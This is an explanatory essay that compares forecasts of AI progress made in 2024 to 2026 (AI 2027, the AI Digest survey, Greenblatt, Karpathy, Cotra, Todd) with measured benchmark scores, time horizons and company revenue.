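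The premise about AI research came true late. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The first serious evidence that AI was speeding up a company's overall progress came more than a year later, from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Altman's sentence and the AI 2027 scenario

Altman wrote that in 2025 people "may see" AI agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output, as quoted in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). The words "may see" make his prediction hard to score. Agents did join the workforce in programming, and by early September customers were paying for Claude Code at a rate of more than $500 million a year. There is no good evidence that agents had materially changed companies' output by the end of 2025, and productivity trials were inconclusive even for programmers.

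AI 2027 is easier to score because it gives numbers. It also describes the agents of mid-2025 in some detail. In its scenario, companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The agents ask before buying anything, and few people use them. Other agents begin to transform coding and research, although they are unreliable and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month.

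This forecast described ChatGPT agent and Claude Code well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) judges it broadly accurate, apart from details such as how often people would give agents instructions through Slack. But the AI Futures Project was grading its own forecast, and Operator had already been out for more than two months when the scenario was published.

Their numbers were less accurate.

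| Quantity | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OSWorld, mid-2025 | 65% | About 60% in early August |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a gain of 13 percentage points from a starting level of 72%, and the best score rose by 2.5. Overall, they estimate that measured progress moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The scenario's year of takeoff, from January to December 2027, begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, it would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029:

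$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months}, \qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months}$$

The authors averaged the predictions by category because 7 of the 15 concern computing power. Counting each prediction equally would give an average of 75% instead. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace of one central forecast from their model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

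Their score for AI's effect on research may be too harsh. AI Futures Project (2026) explains that they set the starting level for early 2025 too high because they wrote the scenario before METR published its slowdown result. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note to the grading that raises the overall pace to about 75%. At that pace, the takeoff would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

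### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, in a survey open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they were far from a random sample. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

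Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
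| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of benchmark scores were good, considering that they came from people who expected very fast progress. Some were too high and others too low, so there was no general tendency to exaggerate. Some respondents guessed too low on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on hacking tests.

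The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, from August 2024. By the end of that year, revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected growth of 3.4 times. From the correct starting point, that would have given about $22 billion, still less than three quarters of the actual figure.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

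A smaller crowd made a mistake similar to the survey's on SWE-bench Verified. In autumn 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) expected agents to reach that score by January 7, 2026. They did so sometime between late February and September.

### Greenblatt and Karpathy revise their views

In July 2025, Greenblatt predicted a time horizon of 2.75 hours for GPT-5. He doubled o3's 1.5 hours to account for the four months between the releases, then rounded down. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 2 hours and 41 minutes excluding runs that failed for spurious reasons. His forecast was therefore too high by at most about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress.

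ryan_greenblatt became more cautious after GPT-5 fell far short of the eight-hour time horizon that very fast progress might have produced. He thought a one-time gain from o3 might explain even the 135-day doubling time he had found for 2025, and he expected one of about 170 days over the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

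That forecast was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, a 170-day doubling time gives about 16 hours in November 2026 and 40 hours in July 2027. METR measured a horizon of roughly a working week about eight months before then, though on new tasks. In February 2026, six months after GPT-5's result, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour horizon he had associated with very fast progress.

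Greenblatt's forecasts changed direction in spring 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, slightly higher than at the start of 2025. He now expected agents to reach a time horizon of years or even decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

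Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made the best-known case for expecting slow progress. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He meant an agent that a company could hire like an employee or an intern. Such an agent would have to be more intelligent, use a computer well and remember what people tell it, and he thought solving these problems would take about ten years. He gave no calculation and called the estimate an intuition from about 15 years in the field.

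Four months later, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* calls this a dramatic reversal.

Karpathy changed his mind about programming, where progress surprised him within two months. But he had already used coding agents every day in October and found them extremely impressive. His prediction was about an artificial employee, and agents still fell short of that in November 2026, when none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for staff. The programmer Simon Willison, who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, attributed his disagreement with Karpathy to their different definitions of an agent (Willison, 2025).

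### Forecasts made in 2026

In January 2026, Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, how long the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least one attempt.

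In March, Cotra called her original forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's result in November is much closer to 40 hours, the top of her original range, than to 100. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach only about 50 hours by December 31, so her revised guess may have been too high, although her original forecast was too low. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, and Cotra had doubted that anyone could measure such long horizons.

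Another forecast from early 2026 was that progress would slow because, as Ord also argued, RL would soon take up a sizable share of compute. The forecaster expected horizons to go from doubling about every 3.5 months to doubling every seven months by 2027, but also thought further acceleration was possible. By November there was no sign of the slowdown.

Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, which she scored in August. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI reached milestones like these 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecast, with AI systems getting perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress in practical organisation was roughly as she had forecast. It was unclear whether an agent could plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, and none was close to organising a wedding with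 100 guests.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

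His own forecasts were also mostly too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he guessed too low because he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and because he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on an S-curve it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

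FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake matters. Plotting the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, turns an S-curve into a straight line. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the score rose from 2% to 40.7%, a gain of 3.5 units. Nine more months at that rate would give about 90%, close to the actual 94%. Progress in 2026 was therefore only a little faster than in 2025, though a forecaster who extrapolated in percentage points would have expected about 70%.

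In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made the largest revision of all in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

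The group had already revised its forecasts several times. Its timelines lengthened over 2025, then shortened in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The shift was partly due to new data, but Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later called it a huge weakness of the method that nobody knows which horizon is enough.

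The November revision relies most heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's forecast had given that outcome a probability below 4%, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why their model had been so wrong. But METR's range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Most of the key evidence behind the revision is secret, which is a reason to be cautious about a change this large.

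### Errors about scores, dates and products

Using dates makes it easier to compare an error of 20 percentage points on a benchmark with an error of 16 hours in a time horizon.

| Forecast | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified (Metaculus) | January 2026 | Between late February and September 2026 |
| 80% horizon of three hours (most forecasters, according to Todd) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
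| 40-hour horizon (Greenblatt's rate from August 2025) | July 2027 | About November 2026 |
| $90 billion annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | By July 2026 |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem (survey of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Most of the errors are shorter than a year, but mathematics is a large exception. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems about 28 years before the researchers' median date, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

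Forecasters often overestimated progress on one measure and underestimated it on another. For 2025, Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark score but predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. AI 2027 also overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and underestimated revenue, and its revenue error has grown. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By contrast, Todd's benchmark forecasts were much too low, and he thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

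Revenue from agents can grow faster than their reliability because customers don't need an agent that works alone. A programmer will pay for one that often fails if its good work is easy to recognise. Agents can therefore earn high revenue without being able to replace employees, and they can be useful even if progress on unsupervised office work is slow. Patel thinks models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. His view describes the wedding planner better than it describes Claude Code.

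When a forecast was made also influenced whether it was too high or too low. Most of the forecasts that proved too high were made before the summer of 2025, soon after o3's surprising results. Greenblatt became more cautious that August, and AI 2027 moved its dates back over the year. Opus 4.5 and the change Karpathy noticed came only at the end of the year. Forecasters who judged the year in August had only about eight months of evidence since o3's announcement, too little to tell whether an argument had failed or needed another six months.
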